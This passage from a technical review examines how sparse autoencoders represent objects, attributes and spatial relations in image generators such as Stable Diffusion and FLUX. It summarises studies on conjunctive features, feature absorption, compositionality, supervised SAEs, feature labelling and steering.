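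A probe that can select which positions to read can recover nearly all the information. However, the scenes were crowded and artificial, and a successful probe doesn't prove that the network itself uses the information. Huang, Li and colleagues also did not train an SAE.

### Combined features and what they cost

One way to get a relation into the code is to give each combination its own feature. A conjunctive feature for "red cube" differs from one for "blue cube", so even a pooled code can then record which colour goes with which shape. The drawback is the number of features. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate features or 100 conjunctive ones. A feature for every ordered pair of different coloured shapes in each of eight spatial relations makes

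$$100\times99\times8=79{,}200$$

The earlier example dictionary of 5,120 features has room for the 100 but not for the 79,200. Adding four materials raises the number of separate features only from 20 to 24, but it raises the number of ordered combinations from 79,200 to 1,276,800.

Each combination is also rare. Yeung and colleagues used 50,000 captions for their SAE. If each caption described exactly one of the 79,200 arrangements, most arrangements would appear once or not at all. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring architecture", both concepts may be common enough for an SAE to find, while the combination is too rare. A feature for that combination would exist in the network but be missing from the SAE's dictionary.

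A generator that relied only on whole-scene features would have trouble with arrangements it had never seen. But Qwen-Image got most positions right on the randomly combined prompts of *GenEval 2*, so it probably represents position in a way that needs fewer features.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe several candidates. In the simplest, the network multiplies the vector of one object by a matrix $A$ and the vector of the other by a matrix $B$, and adds the results:

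$$r=Ax+By$$

The matrices act as slots. If $A$ is for the object on the left and $B$ is for the object on the right, swapping the objects changes the sum. With two slots, the 20 colour and shape features become 40, and eight more can represent the relation, for a total of 48 features instead of 79,200. This scheme is plausible for transformers because attention layers multiply vectors by matrices in a similar way.

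Slots split "red" into one direction for the left slot and another for the right, and an SAE lists them as two unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. A researcher who found only the left one could detect red objects on the left quite well but fail to change the colour of anything on the right. Each additional slot adds another 20 features and increases the interference between directions.

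*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) starts from a similar problem with numbers: a plain sum of digit vectors is the same for 2, 1, 7 and for 2, 7, 1. It discusses tensor products as a remedy. The network pairs each content vector $c_i$ with a role vector $r_i$, such as "first" or "second", by multiplying every number in one with every number in the other:

$$T=\sum_i c_i\,r_i^{\top}$$

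To recover what fills role $j$, the network multiplies $T$ by a vector $u_j$ chosen so that $r_j\cdot u_j=1$ and $r_i\cdot u_j=0$ for all other roles. All the other terms are then zero, leaving $c_j$. But two vectors of 1,280 numbers produce a table of 1,638,400 numbers, which the network would have to compress back into 1,280. If any feature can pair with any other, 20 features also produce 400 pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study that looked for such mechanisms in CLIP and reported largely negative results.

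An SAE would have even more trouble with identifiers. In some language models, a small part of the activation holds an identifier, a vector that is similar for a word and its attribute and so links them. The identifier need not mean anything beyond that link, and it can differ from one prompt to the next. An SAE learns directions that recur across many examples, so it may learn no feature for the link even though the activations encode which attribute belongs to which object.

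The alternative to all these schemes is to leave the relation out of the code. The positions of the cube and the sphere keep their own features, and a later layer compares them when the relation is needed. Attention can do this, and small generators trained on spatial relations depend on an attention head to handle those relations. The dictionary stays at 20 features, but it has no "left of" feature to find or strengthen.

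A researcher would have to look at pairs of positions instead. There is a precedent in BERT, an older language model, where researchers found a matrix $M$ such that

$$\lVert Mt_i-Mt_j\rVert^2\approx\text{distance between words } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the sentence's grammatical tree}$$

Here $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the activations of the two words, and neither alone contains the distance. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on such differences between activations to see whether features for relations appear. They call their arguments conjectural and tested none of these mechanisms.

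### Why sparsity favours combinations

An SAE can learn a conjunctive feature even when the network keeps the two concepts separate. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that the L1 penalty encourages this. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1 and always occur together at strength 1. The activation is $d_1+d_2$. An SAE can rebuild it exactly from two features, or from one feature that points halfway between them:

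$$1\cdot d_1+1\cdot d_2\quad\text{or}\quad\sqrt2\cdot\frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The two separate features have an L1 penalty of 2, and the merged one has a penalty of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. For three features that always occur together, the penalties are 3 and about 1.73.

Merging can reduce the sparsity penalty even if the features sometimes occur alone. Suppose they occur together in a fraction $p$ of the cases where at least one is present. With two separate features, the average penalty is $1+p$. Adding a third feature for the combination reduces this to about $1+0.41p$, which is lower for any $p$ above zero. The size of the dictionary limits the number of combinations, since a feature for a rare pair takes a place where another feature could reduce the loss more.

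In the earlier example, "cup" added a vector of length 10 and the relation added one of length 1. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the penalty is 11 for separate features and $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05, for a merged "cup on the left" feature. Merging therefore removes nearly all of the penalty that the relation adds. If the autoencoder has enough features, the penalty favours specific ones such as "cup on the left" and "book on the left" over a general feature for being on the left.

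Other sparsity rules create a similar incentive. Under TopK, a merged feature uses one of the $k$ places instead of two. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, and finds that they mix correlated features when the limit on active features is too low. A limit that is too high also leads to mixed features. According to the paper, most commonly used SAEs for language models have too low a limit.

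Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using a network small enough for the right answer to be known. Each input combined one feature from each of two pairs, such as one of two colours and one of two shapes, and the four combinations were equally common. The network compressed each input into two numbers and then rebuilt it. It placed the features of one pair at opposite ends of one axis and those of the other pair at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis, so each combination lay on a diagonal.

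The researchers then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on those two numbers. When both features in an input always had the same strength, only one of five SAEs found even a single original feature. The other learned directions pointed along or near the diagonals, at the combinations. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned almost perfect combinations at nearly every setting. A few runs found the original features, but other runs with the same settings found combinations and had a lower loss, so better training would not have removed the combinations.

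Pairs are arguably the natural units when every input is a pair, so Anders and colleagues repeated the experiment with 75% of the inputs containing only one feature. More SAEs then recovered the original features, but no learning rate or penalty strength produced them reliably. An extra penalty on overlapping directions did not help.

The toy model is a special case because two sets of two make four features and four pairs, so representing the pairs takes no more room than representing the separate features. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are five times as many pairs as features, and each pair is ten times rarer than its parts. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to return to separate features in such cases. They leave open what happens when two particular features are strongly correlated, as "red" and "stop sign" are in photographs.

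These results make it harder to tell whether a feature represents a relation. An SAE may learn a "red apple" feature only because red apples are common, and the same dictionary may describe a blue apple as "blue" plus "apple". Such a feature would still distinguish a red apple with a blue cup from a blue apple with a red cup, but finding it would reveal more about the training pictures than about how the generator assigns colours to objects.

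### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries have room for narrower features. Several of these can replace one general feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a dictionary for a small language model that had one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in text about poetry, but no feature for English prepositions in general.

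As a dictionary grows, its features split, and it may begin to separate scarlet from crimson. But it may also split "red" by the objects it appears on, if that reduces the loss more. So if an SAE has no features that distinguish two breeds of dog, the generator may ignore the difference, or the SAE may have used its features for something else.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stays inactive in some cases where it applies, because a more specific feature already includes its direction. This lowers the L1 penalty. Suppose that a husky's activation is the sum of the "dog" direction and a perpendicular direction for what makes huskies different, both of length 1. The penalty is 2 with a separate feature for each direction, but 1.41 with a single "husky" feature that combines them. The "dog" feature then responds to poodles and terriers but not to huskies, so it looks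 like a good dog detector unless someone tests it on huskies.

If huskies have their own feature and the "dog" feature doesn't activate for them, switching off "dog" would leave them in place. Concept removal can also fail in other ways, such as when two concepts share a feature. A feature for "left of" could miss cases just as "dog" misses huskies. If cups to the left of saucers are common enough to have their own feature, the general "left of" feature may not activate for them. It would then fail the reading test on those pictures, even if the generator represents the relation in the same way every time.

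### Do codes and effects add up?

If an SAE splits an activation into independent concepts, adding a concept to a description should add features and leave the existing ones in place. Changing two features together should also have the combined effect of changing each one separately. Two studies from 2026 tested these expectations in language models, and one also used a toy model, so neither result has been shown for image generators.

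In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) looked at which features are active. They first generated artificial activations from known directions and trained SAEs on them. When the SAE was wide enough, the features active for two concepts together were close to the union of the features active for each concept alone.

They then tested language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters on sentences such as "This is a shovel." and "This is a yellow shovel." Each of the 200 sequences started with a bare noun and added as many as five adjectives. At the noun's position, they counted how many of the features active for the bare noun became inactive once adjectives were added. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so few should have become inactive, but typically 20 to 60% did, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

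Most of the lost features were not strongly suppressed. In the smallest model, about 80% of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers had scores close to zero at the noun. In that model's middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier, so some of the information may have moved or already been used. Absorption, in which a feature for "yellow shovel" replaces the one for "shovel", could explain part of the loss. But SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern, and Bolik and colleagues conclude that absorption is not the main cause.

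The count treats a feature that drops just below its threshold the same as one that was strongly active and became inactive, so the codes may look less stable than the activations are. The adjectives also move the noun later in the sentence, which may account for some of the change. Still, if someone identifies "cube" features using the word on its own, many of them could be inactive in "a small red metal cube".

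Bolik and colleagues also tested whether the features capture finer distinctions within a category, such as people's view that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. They ranked the members of each category by how many active features they shared with the category's name. In the smallest model, these rankings had almost no correlation with human judgments for most categories.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) studied the effects of SAE features on a network's output instead of the SAE's codes. An SAE's decoder adds directions, but the network's later layers can respond to two directions together in a way that neither produces alone. If keeping feature A raises the score for the right answer by 0.2, keeping B raises it by 0.3, and keeping both raises it by 0.9, the interaction is 0.9 − (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

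For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed 384 random subsets and recorded a score for the model's behaviour each time. They used 256 of the subsets to fit a formula for the score $g$ when the features in a set $S$ remain:

$$g(S)\approx\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i+\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}}\theta_{ij}$$

Without the last sum, the formula is purely additive and has 17 coefficients. Including the pairs brings the number to 137. The predictions were tested on the other 128 subsets.

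Simple addition worked well in most cases. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left 2.2% of the variation unexplained with the SAE's directions and 12.0% with random directions spanning the same space. The SAE's directions did better in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, which is evidence that SAE features are more independent in their effects than arbitrary directions. Including pairs raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.978 to 0.996.

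Steering was much less additive than removing features. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and scored the model on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Summing the directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation in scores unexplained and gave a rank correlation of 0.587. Including interactions between pairs reduced the unexplained variation to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.779. One possible reason steering is less additive is that adding directions pushes activations further from their usual range than removing features does. Consistent with this, halving the amount removed in the first experiment made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings.

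The pair terms don't represent relations in the sense needed here. $\theta_{ij}$ has no direction, so a term for "cube" and "sphere" is the same whichever object is on the left. Each term also describes only the effect on one score for one prompt. Ma and colleagues mention polynomial SAEs, whose decoders include products of features. A product could describe how "red" and "cube" combine at one position, but it also has the same value in either order, so it could not by itself distinguish a role swap from the original.

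### Giving each concept its own block

Supervised SAEs avoid some of these problems by fixing in advance what each part of the code represents. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) tried this on the prompt embeddings produced by Stable Diffusion 3.5's T5 text encoder. They listed concepts such as blond hair, blue eyes, sitting, holding a gun and being on a boat, and gave each a block of ten numbers. The block has the same ten learned values in every prompt that contains the concept and is zero in all other prompts.

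There is no encoder, because the labels already determine which blocks are active. Training adjusts the values and a linear decoder so that together they rebuild each prompt's embedding:

$$\hat x_i=\sum_{k\in S_i}W_k\,\sigma(y_k)$$

where $S_i$ is the set of concepts in prompt $i$, $y_k$ holds the ten values for concept $k$, $W_k$ is the part of the decoder that reads them, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function such as one that sets negative values to zero. No sparsity penalty is necessary, so nothing pushes the SAE to merge concepts that often occur together.

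El Harzli and colleagues also argue that the method should generalise to new combinations of concepts. Each block has to work in every prompt that contains its concept, whatever else the prompt mentions. Theoretical work on networks with freely adjustable features finds that training through a shared linear decoder tends to spread these features out and make them nearly uncorrelated. If that happens here, the blocks should interfere little with each other, and a new combination is a new choice of terms in the sum. The theory makes this plausible here but does not prove it.

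The researchers trained on about 1,500 prompts, which took 12 minutes on one graphics card. They withheld some combinations. For example, no training prompt put a blond, blue-eyed character on horseback. When they started from a brown-haired, blue-eyed girl on horseback and replaced the hair block with the one for blond hair, the hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected. In other examples, they removed a gun from a character's hand or replaced it with a cup of coffee.

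They concede that hair colour may be an easy case and that edits sometimes change other parts of the image. They report no measurements of these other changes and no comparison with other editing methods. The new combinations were also fairly close to the training prompts. One of their starting prompts describes a blond girl with blue eyes in a car, so the hair and eye colours had apparently occurred together, though not in the tested settings.

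Each concept's block of ten numbers has the same values in every prompt, so $W_k\,\sigma(y_k)$ is always the same vector. The trained model therefore has one fixed direction per concept, and larger blocks would not let it express anything more. It also has only one list of concepts for the whole prompt, so it has the same problem as the pooled code. "A blond woman and a brown-haired man" and "a brown-haired woman and a blond man" activate the same blocks and get the same reconstruction. The experiment did not include such a swap, and it treated "holding a gun" as a single concept, with no separate parts for the person, the action and the object.

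Labels can also name a relation. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2, an early language model they had trained further on questions about 1,000 invented people. Each question was about one of six relations, such as a person's birth city or university. They first trained an SAE in the ordinary way, then continued with labels so that each relation activated its own feature. Another loss term reduced the correlation between these features and the unlabelled ones.

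Swapping one relation feature for another made the model answer a different question about the same person, such as which university they attended instead of which city they were born in. The swap worked in 94.8% of tests on single-relation questions. Each feature applied to many people, so it represented the relation in general, unlike the conjunctive features for coloured shapes. Yang and colleagues point out that the neat match between features and relations comes from the labels and need not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the information.

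Their features also identify only the type of relation. A feature for "mentor of" does not specify who is the mentor and who is the student, which in these questions is clear from the wording. An image model with a "left of" feature trained in the same way would still have to represent elsewhere which object goes on the left.

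## What individual features respond to

Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of numbered, unlabeled features. Researchers mostly work out what a feature represents by looking at what activates it. They have done this for several image generators, and a few of the features they describe concern how a picture is arranged.

### How a feature gets its name

The usual first step in finding what a feature responds to is to pass many images through the network and sort them by how strongly the feature responds. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) scores each image by the feature's average activation over all positions. This favours images in which the feature is active at many positions. An image in which a feature reaches 4 at two of 64 positions and is zero elsewhere averages 0.125, so it ranks below an image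 with a value of 0.2 everywhere. If a feature were active only where a cup stands next to a book, its clearest examples could rank low.

A person or a vision-language model can then describe each feature. Shabalin and colleagues marked in blue where each feature was active on its top images and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe what the feature was capturing. The same model then scored how well the description fitted, one image at a time. Tinaz and colleagues avoided language models because they can miscount objects, get positions wrong and mention things that are not in the picture. They generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used standard programs to detect and outline the objects. If a feature's active area overlapped an object's outline closely enough, they gave the feature that object's name.

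This procedure cannot name a relation such as "left of", because a relation has no outline. A feature for "left of" would get either no name or the name of an object it happened to overlap. Gemini could in principle describe a relation, but its instructions directed it to the highlighted parts of each image.

Probes start from a label, such as a dog's breed. If a probe can predict the label from the activations, they contain that information, but no single feature necessarily represents it. Another method creates an image from scratch and adjusts it until a feature responds as strongly as possible.

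None of these methods shows what a feature does during generation. A feature may respond to stop signs without helping the model draw them.

A feature's top images can also mislead about what it responds to. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of the pictures labelled "leatherback sea turtle" in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, show a beach, while only 15% show the animal underwater. A feature for wet sand could therefore have many turtles among its top images.

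### Breeds, shapes and poses

Features make finer distinctions in some layers than in others. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) added a little noise to labelled photographs and passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. They averaged each layer's activations over all positions and trained SAEs on the averages. Each SAE had 81,920 features, of which 32 could be active per image. These features therefore describe how the model processes an existing photograph, and others may matter when it generates an image from a prompt.

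In the bottleneck, features for pet photographs tended to group animals in similar positions or poses, whatever their breed. In the second stage of the U-Net's upsampling half, some features responded mostly to one breed, such as Keeshonds or Samoyeds. One stage later, features grouped textures such as grass. But for Caltech-101, a dataset whose categories include sailing ships and elephants, the bottleneck features separated the categories best, probably because the objects have such different shapes.

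Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 100 features per layer from each feature's top ten images. It classified 47% of the features in the second enlarging stage as specific to a class, compared with 25% in the bottleneck. It classified 11% of the features in the second enlarging stage as "very coarse", compared with 22% in the bottleneck. The instructions gave foreground objects in similar places as an example of "very coarse". Kim and colleagues warn that these judgments are noisy and sensitive to the instructions.

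They relied more on a second measure, the standard deviation of the class numbers among a feature's top ten images. A feature that responds to only one breed scores 0. The average was 8.59 in the second enlarging stage and 9.48 in the bottleneck. If the pet dataset's 37 breeds are numbered 1 to 37, ten random images would score about 10. Even in the best layer, most features probably mix several breeds, so the clear examples for Keeshonds and Samoyeds are not typical.

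The generator itself distinguishes breeds much better than this. Kim and colleagues also trained a classifier on each layer's activations, and the table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pet breeds | Aircraft models | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 70.0 | 51.8 | 87.6 |
| First enlarging stage | 73.3 | 50.5 | 86.5 |
| Second enlarging stage | 88.6 | 65.1 | 87.7 |
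| Third enlarging stage | 81.6 | 50.3 | 81.1 |

Guessing would identify the correct breed about 3% of the time. The classifier used the full grid of activations rather than the SAE's features, so its success shows that the activations can separate breeds, but not that the dictionary has a feature for each one.

The prompt changed the activations too. When it named the breed that CLIP had guessed from the photograph, accuracy in the bottleneck rose from 70% to 85%. Part of this increase is trivial, because the prompt often named the correct breed. But with "a photo of a pet", which doesn't name a breed, accuracy in the second enlarging stage fell by about 3 percentage points. The same photograph can therefore produce different activations, and possibly different active features, depending on the prompt.

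Kim and colleagues also examined DiT, a diffusion transformer that generates objects from a fixed list of classes. Its best block matched the U-Net's 88.6% on breeds, but they found no features in it that grouped pictures by pose or placement. They suggest that transformers have a weaker built-in tendency to represent space than U-Nets.

It is also unclear how much the U-Net's "pose" features reflect position, because Kim and colleagues averaged the activations across positions. A close-up of a dog fills more positions with fur than a full-length picture, so the averages can differ without containing any information about where the dog is. They list camera angle among the properties that features capture, but did not test it separately.

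### Layout in the first step, style in the middle

Tinaz and colleagues studied features during generation. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, at three blocks in and around the bottleneck. Each SAE had 5,120 features, with 10 or 20 active per position.

They then tried to predict where each object named in a prompt would appear in the finished picture. At every position, they looked up the object names attached to the most active features. They converted these names to word vectors, which are similar for words with similar meanings, and compared them with the vector for a noun in the prompt. Positions with a close match formed the predicted area for that noun. They scored the prediction by dividing the overlap between the predicted area and the object's actual area by the total area the two covered.

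The average score over 5,000 prompts was about 0.26 for the bottleneck at the first step, when the generator's own estimate of the picture shows nothing recognisable. Two areas of equal size with this score overlap by about 41% of each area, so the features predict an object's rough location but not its outline.

Some of this overlap could come from how images are usually composed, since skies are at the top and main subjects are often near the centre. Tinaz and colleagues don't report how well a guess from the noun alone would do.

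The score rose until about the middle step and then levelled off. Features also became more specific. At the middle step, the predicted area for "church" covered the whole building. At the last step it left out the doors and windows, which more specific features probably covered instead.

To test whether the features affect the picture, the researchers tried to confine an object to one quadrant. They took all the features $c$ named after the object and aimed for these values at each position $p$:

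$$\tilde f_c(p)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } p \text{ is in the chosen quadrant}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers tested ten objects in all four quadrants. To change the style, they added the direction of a feature for cartoons, beach scenes or paintings at every position. They then used CLIP to measure whether the picture had become more similar to the target concept. The last column of the table shows how much the style intervention changed the picture, with higher numbers meaning a larger visible difference.

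| Stage of the intervention | Object in the chosen quadrant | More similar to target style | Change in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Chance accuracy for the quadrants is 25%. For style, any increase in similarity counted as a success, so even random changes might succeed about half the time. In the early stage, the style features rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. In the middle stage, they changed the style and left the objects in place. In the final stage, they changed only fine texture.

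The quadrant results fit the idea that layout settles early, but the researchers used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The weaker interventions in the later stages might explain part of the drop. A stronger intervention in the middle stage might not have moved the objects either, because a strength of 400 already distorted the pictures. In one of them, strengthening "book" in the top-left quadrant turned a teacup into a book and left the large book where it was.

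### Does predicting a layout mean representing a relation?

If the predicted areas for "cup" and "book" were accurate, someone could compare them to see which object is on the left, as with an SAE's feature maps. However, Tinaz and colleagues scored each noun separately and did not check whether the predicted areas put pairs of objects in the right order.

Correctly predicting where objects will appear from a generator's features doesn't show that the generator represents the relation in the prompt. An object's position depends partly on the random starting noise. If the prompt were "a cup left of a book" but the words "left of" had no effect and the noise determined where the cup and book went, the features could predict their positions just as well. A better test would be to generate "a cup left of a book" and "a book left of a cup" from the same starting noise and check whether the predicted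 positions swap.

The quadrant experiment has a similar limitation. Using the "dog" and "book" features to move a dog to the left and a book to the right would produce a picture of a dog left of a book, but the researcher would have supplied the relation by choosing the quadrants.

Tinaz and colleagues found some features that were active in certain corners, along edges or in straight bands, regardless of what the picture showed there. These location features could help to record where an object is, but the researchers suspect they are artefacts of training. When too few meaningful features apply at a position, a TopK SAE may use location features to reduce the remaining error. The researchers did not test whether changing a location feature moves an object.

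### Dictionaries and neurons in FLUX.1

Shabalin and colleagues studied a newer and much larger generator, but only at the first step, when its input is pure noise. They trained most of their SAEs on the one-step version of FLUX.1 at 256 by 256 pixels. Nearly all the variation in its activations lies along a few dozen directions. Rescaling the activations reduced the share of dead SAE features from more than 99% to less than 30%.

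They compared a 64,000-feature SAE with individual neurons and with their dictionary of recorded activations, which gains an entry whenever the existing ones can't reconstruct an activation well. Gemini gave the SAE and the dictionary similar scores and generally scored neurons lower, although a few neurons scored very high.

When the researchers inspected the features by eye, they found that the SAE's features more often represented objects such as hats and faces, while the other dictionary's features represented colours, textures and regions. The automatic scores didn't show this difference between objects and colours, so they are unlikely to single out relations. The SAEs also didn't cover the text stream, which could hold relations.

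Steering with these features worked only when the prompt was related to them. A feature for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". A feature's effect can therefore depend on the rest of the picture, and this isn't visible in its top images.

### Features for diagonals and perspective

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, describe two features that concern how a picture is arranged. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on artistic styles, and an SAE that other researchers had trained on one attention layer in the upsampling half of the U-Net.

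The researchers' method creates an image that activates a chosen feature as strongly as possible. It makes 100 small changes to a compressed image, each in the direction that increases the feature's activation. Penalties discourage values that the generator's decoder cannot turn into a normal picture. When the researchers started from random noise, the result was still noise, so they started instead from a picture made by steering with the same feature.

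For feature 9984, the method produced colourful strokes from the top left to the bottom right. This happened with different random starts and at different denoising steps. The feature's activation reached 10.6, compared with 3 to 4 in normal use. The dataset images that activated it most had different contents but a similar diagonal, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski named it "diagonal composition". They named feature 10272 "inward perspective", and one of its example images came from a prompt for towers in a surrealist style.

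These features could help with layout, but neither represents which object goes where. If a cup is at the top left and a book is at the bottom right, swapping them leaves the diagonal unchanged. Feature 9984 might instead respond to something simpler, such as slanted brushstrokes. Testing the feature on pictures of separate objects placed along a diagonal, with no slanted lines, would help to decide between these explanations.

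The researchers judged the results by eye. They say they studied the first 30 features, yet most of the features they describe are numbered above 9,900, so it is unclear how they chose them.

Steering with feature 9984 did not produce diagonals. The pictures mostly showed uniform grey-beige strokes. Szokalski and Modrzejewski argue that steering shows the later effects of a feature, while their method shows what activates it. They did not test this explanation, and at least three others are possible:

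- The feature may only record a diagonal that other parts of the network have produced.
- The steering formula adds the same amount at every position, which gives later layers no indication of where the diagonal should run.
- The researchers steered only at steps where the feature is normally active. If most of those steps come after the layout has settled, the results of Tinaz and colleagues suggest that steering would come too late.

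Adding the feature along a diagonal band during the first few steps would test the last two. Szokalski and Modrzejewski came across the diagonal feature while developing a general method for visualising features. Neither they nor Kim, Tinaz, Shabalin and their colleagues searched for features that represent relations, so the fact that none of them reported one is weak evidence against such features.

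### Checks against human labels

A feature's name is often someone's guess from a few images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested matches between features and concepts against labels that people had given to photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They trained their SAEs on the image-recognition models CLIP and DINOv2, so the results may not apply to image generators.

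For each label, they first looked for the single feature that was active in the images that best matched the labelled ones. Then they allowed combinations of up to three features. Starting with the best single match, they set aside the images in which it was active and looked for another feature to cover the rest. They counted the label as present if any of the chosen features was active.

Combinations of features matched the labels better than single features for every type of SAE and both sets of photographs. Feature splitting would produce this result. On CLIP activations, even the combinations did worse than linear probes trained directly on the activations, so the SAEs had not turned all of the available information into separate features.

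Combining features with "or" works when a concept has been split into cases, such as red on different kinds of birds, but not for attribute binding. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" split into one feature for stripes and another for the belly. A bird with striped wings and a plain belly could activate both features, so requiring both would not be enough unless the stripes and the belly also had to be in the same place.

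The researchers then tested whether features respond to a change in the picture. They used the image generator FLUX.2 to make pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a plain or striped belly, or a street scene with or without a car. Features matched to the changed label should switch on or off between the two images.

In TopK SAEs trained on birds, features matched the labels better as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A feature can match a label without responding to the labelled attribute itself, for example if it responds to a species that usually has a striped belly. Not all other types of SAE showed this decline on birds.

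Klotz and colleagues also tested the scores that researchers use to judge SAEs. One common score measures how similar a feature's top images are, meaning the images that activate it most strongly. This score hardly changed when they replaced a trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activations, so a high average is weak evidence that features are meaningful.

The edited pairs covered single attributes and the removal of objects, but not relations. The same design could test a role swap with a picture edited so that two objects switch positions.

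Choi and Lim also trained an SAE on CLIP and compared its features with labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. The action labels come closest to relations. But detecting a horse and a person in a riding pose is usually enough to recognise "riding a horse" in ordinary photographs. The photographs don't include horses riding people, so a good match between a feature and the label doesn't show that the feature represents who is riding whom.

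### Concepts that generators leave out

An SAE can also measure what a generator draws, without access to its internal activations. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2. They took 10,000 photographs with captions and had four generators make pictures from the same captions. For each feature $k$, they compared the average activation in the generated pictures, $m'_k$, with the average in the photographs, $m_k$:

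$$\delta_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m'_k-m_k)}}$$

A value of 0.5 means the averages are equal. The researchers called a concept suppressed if $\delta_k$ was below 0.1, which happens when the average activation is at least 2.2 lower in the generated pictures. They called it exaggerated if $\delta_k$ was above 0.9.

The generators suppressed concepts such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white areas of documents, and exaggerated palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Differences tended to be larger for concepts that were rare in the photographs. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had a correlation of 0.82. Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated less with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46), which suggests that some of the gaps depend on the generator and its training.

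The generator might have a feature for a suppressed concept, such as bird feeders, and still draw it too rarely. Some captions also omit things that are in the photograph, so the generator isn't prompted to draw them.

Bohacek and colleagues mention that generators are known to struggle with relations between objects. Averages for one concept at a time can't measure this weakness, because they could stay the same when two objects trade places. Their online tool also lists which concepts tend to occur together, but swapping the objects would not change these lists either.

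## Steering images with individual features

A feature's top images show what activates it. To find out what the feature does, researchers steer with it and compare the resulting image with the one the generator would otherwise have made.

### Adding a direction

To steer with feature $i$, the researcher runs the generator as usual and adds the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ to the activation $x_p$ at chosen positions $p$:

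$$x'_p=x_p+\alpha\,M_p\,d_i$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at the chosen positions and 0 elsewhere. The strength is set by $\alpha$, and a negative value weakens the concept. Because the prompt, starting noise and sampler settings stay the same, any difference between the two pictures comes from the added direction.

Another option is to encode the activation, change one value in the code and decode the result. That replaces the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, so the picture would change even without steering. Adding the direction to the original activation avoids this problem.

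An experiment then needs one score for the wanted change and another for the unwanted change. Researchers usually score the wanted change by using CLIP or a similar model to measure how similar the picture is to a description of the target. Many score the unwanted change with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures and is 0 when the pictures are identical. LPIPS also counts the wanted change when it is measured over the whole picture, so some researchers measure it only outside the mask.

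Generators that exaggerate the difference between runs with and without the prompt, by a factor $w$, need extra care. Suppose that steering shifts the noise estimate by $s$ in whichever run it is applied to. The combined estimate then shifts as follows:

- by $s$ if the researcher steers both runs, because the shift cancels out of the difference;
- by $ws$ if the researcher steers only the run with the prompt;
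- by $(2w-1)s$ if the researcher also subtracts the direction in the run without the prompt.

With $w=5$, the shifts are $s$, $5s$ and $9s$. Real networks don't respond this neatly, but *One-Step is Enough* reports the same pattern in SDXL. A feature for tiger texture had no visible effect when added to both runs, even at twice the strength that worked when it was added to the prompt run alone. Adding it to the prompt run and subtracting it from the other worked best.

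### What the blocks of SDXL Turbo do

*One-Step is Enough* switched off each of the 11 attention blocks in SDXL Turbo's U-Net in turn and chose the four with the largest effect on the picture. It trained SAEs on the updates from each of these blocks, using one-step generations from 1.5 million captions. The table shows what switching off each block changed, and which edits mostly used that block's features in a later test.

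| Block | Effect of switching it off | Edits that mostly used its features |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 (shrinking half) | Changes framing and the size and orientation of objects | Few |
| mid.0 (bottleneck) | Subtle and hard to describe | Few |
| up.0.0 (enlarging half) | Removes local detail, mostly keeps the composition | Objects, content, pose |
| up.0.1 (enlarging half) | Removes most colour and texture | Colour, material, background, style |

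Steering with features from up.0.1 could add a texture to one area and leave most of the picture unchanged. Features from up.0.0, such as one for ears, also acted locally but seemed to need a suitable context, such as a head.

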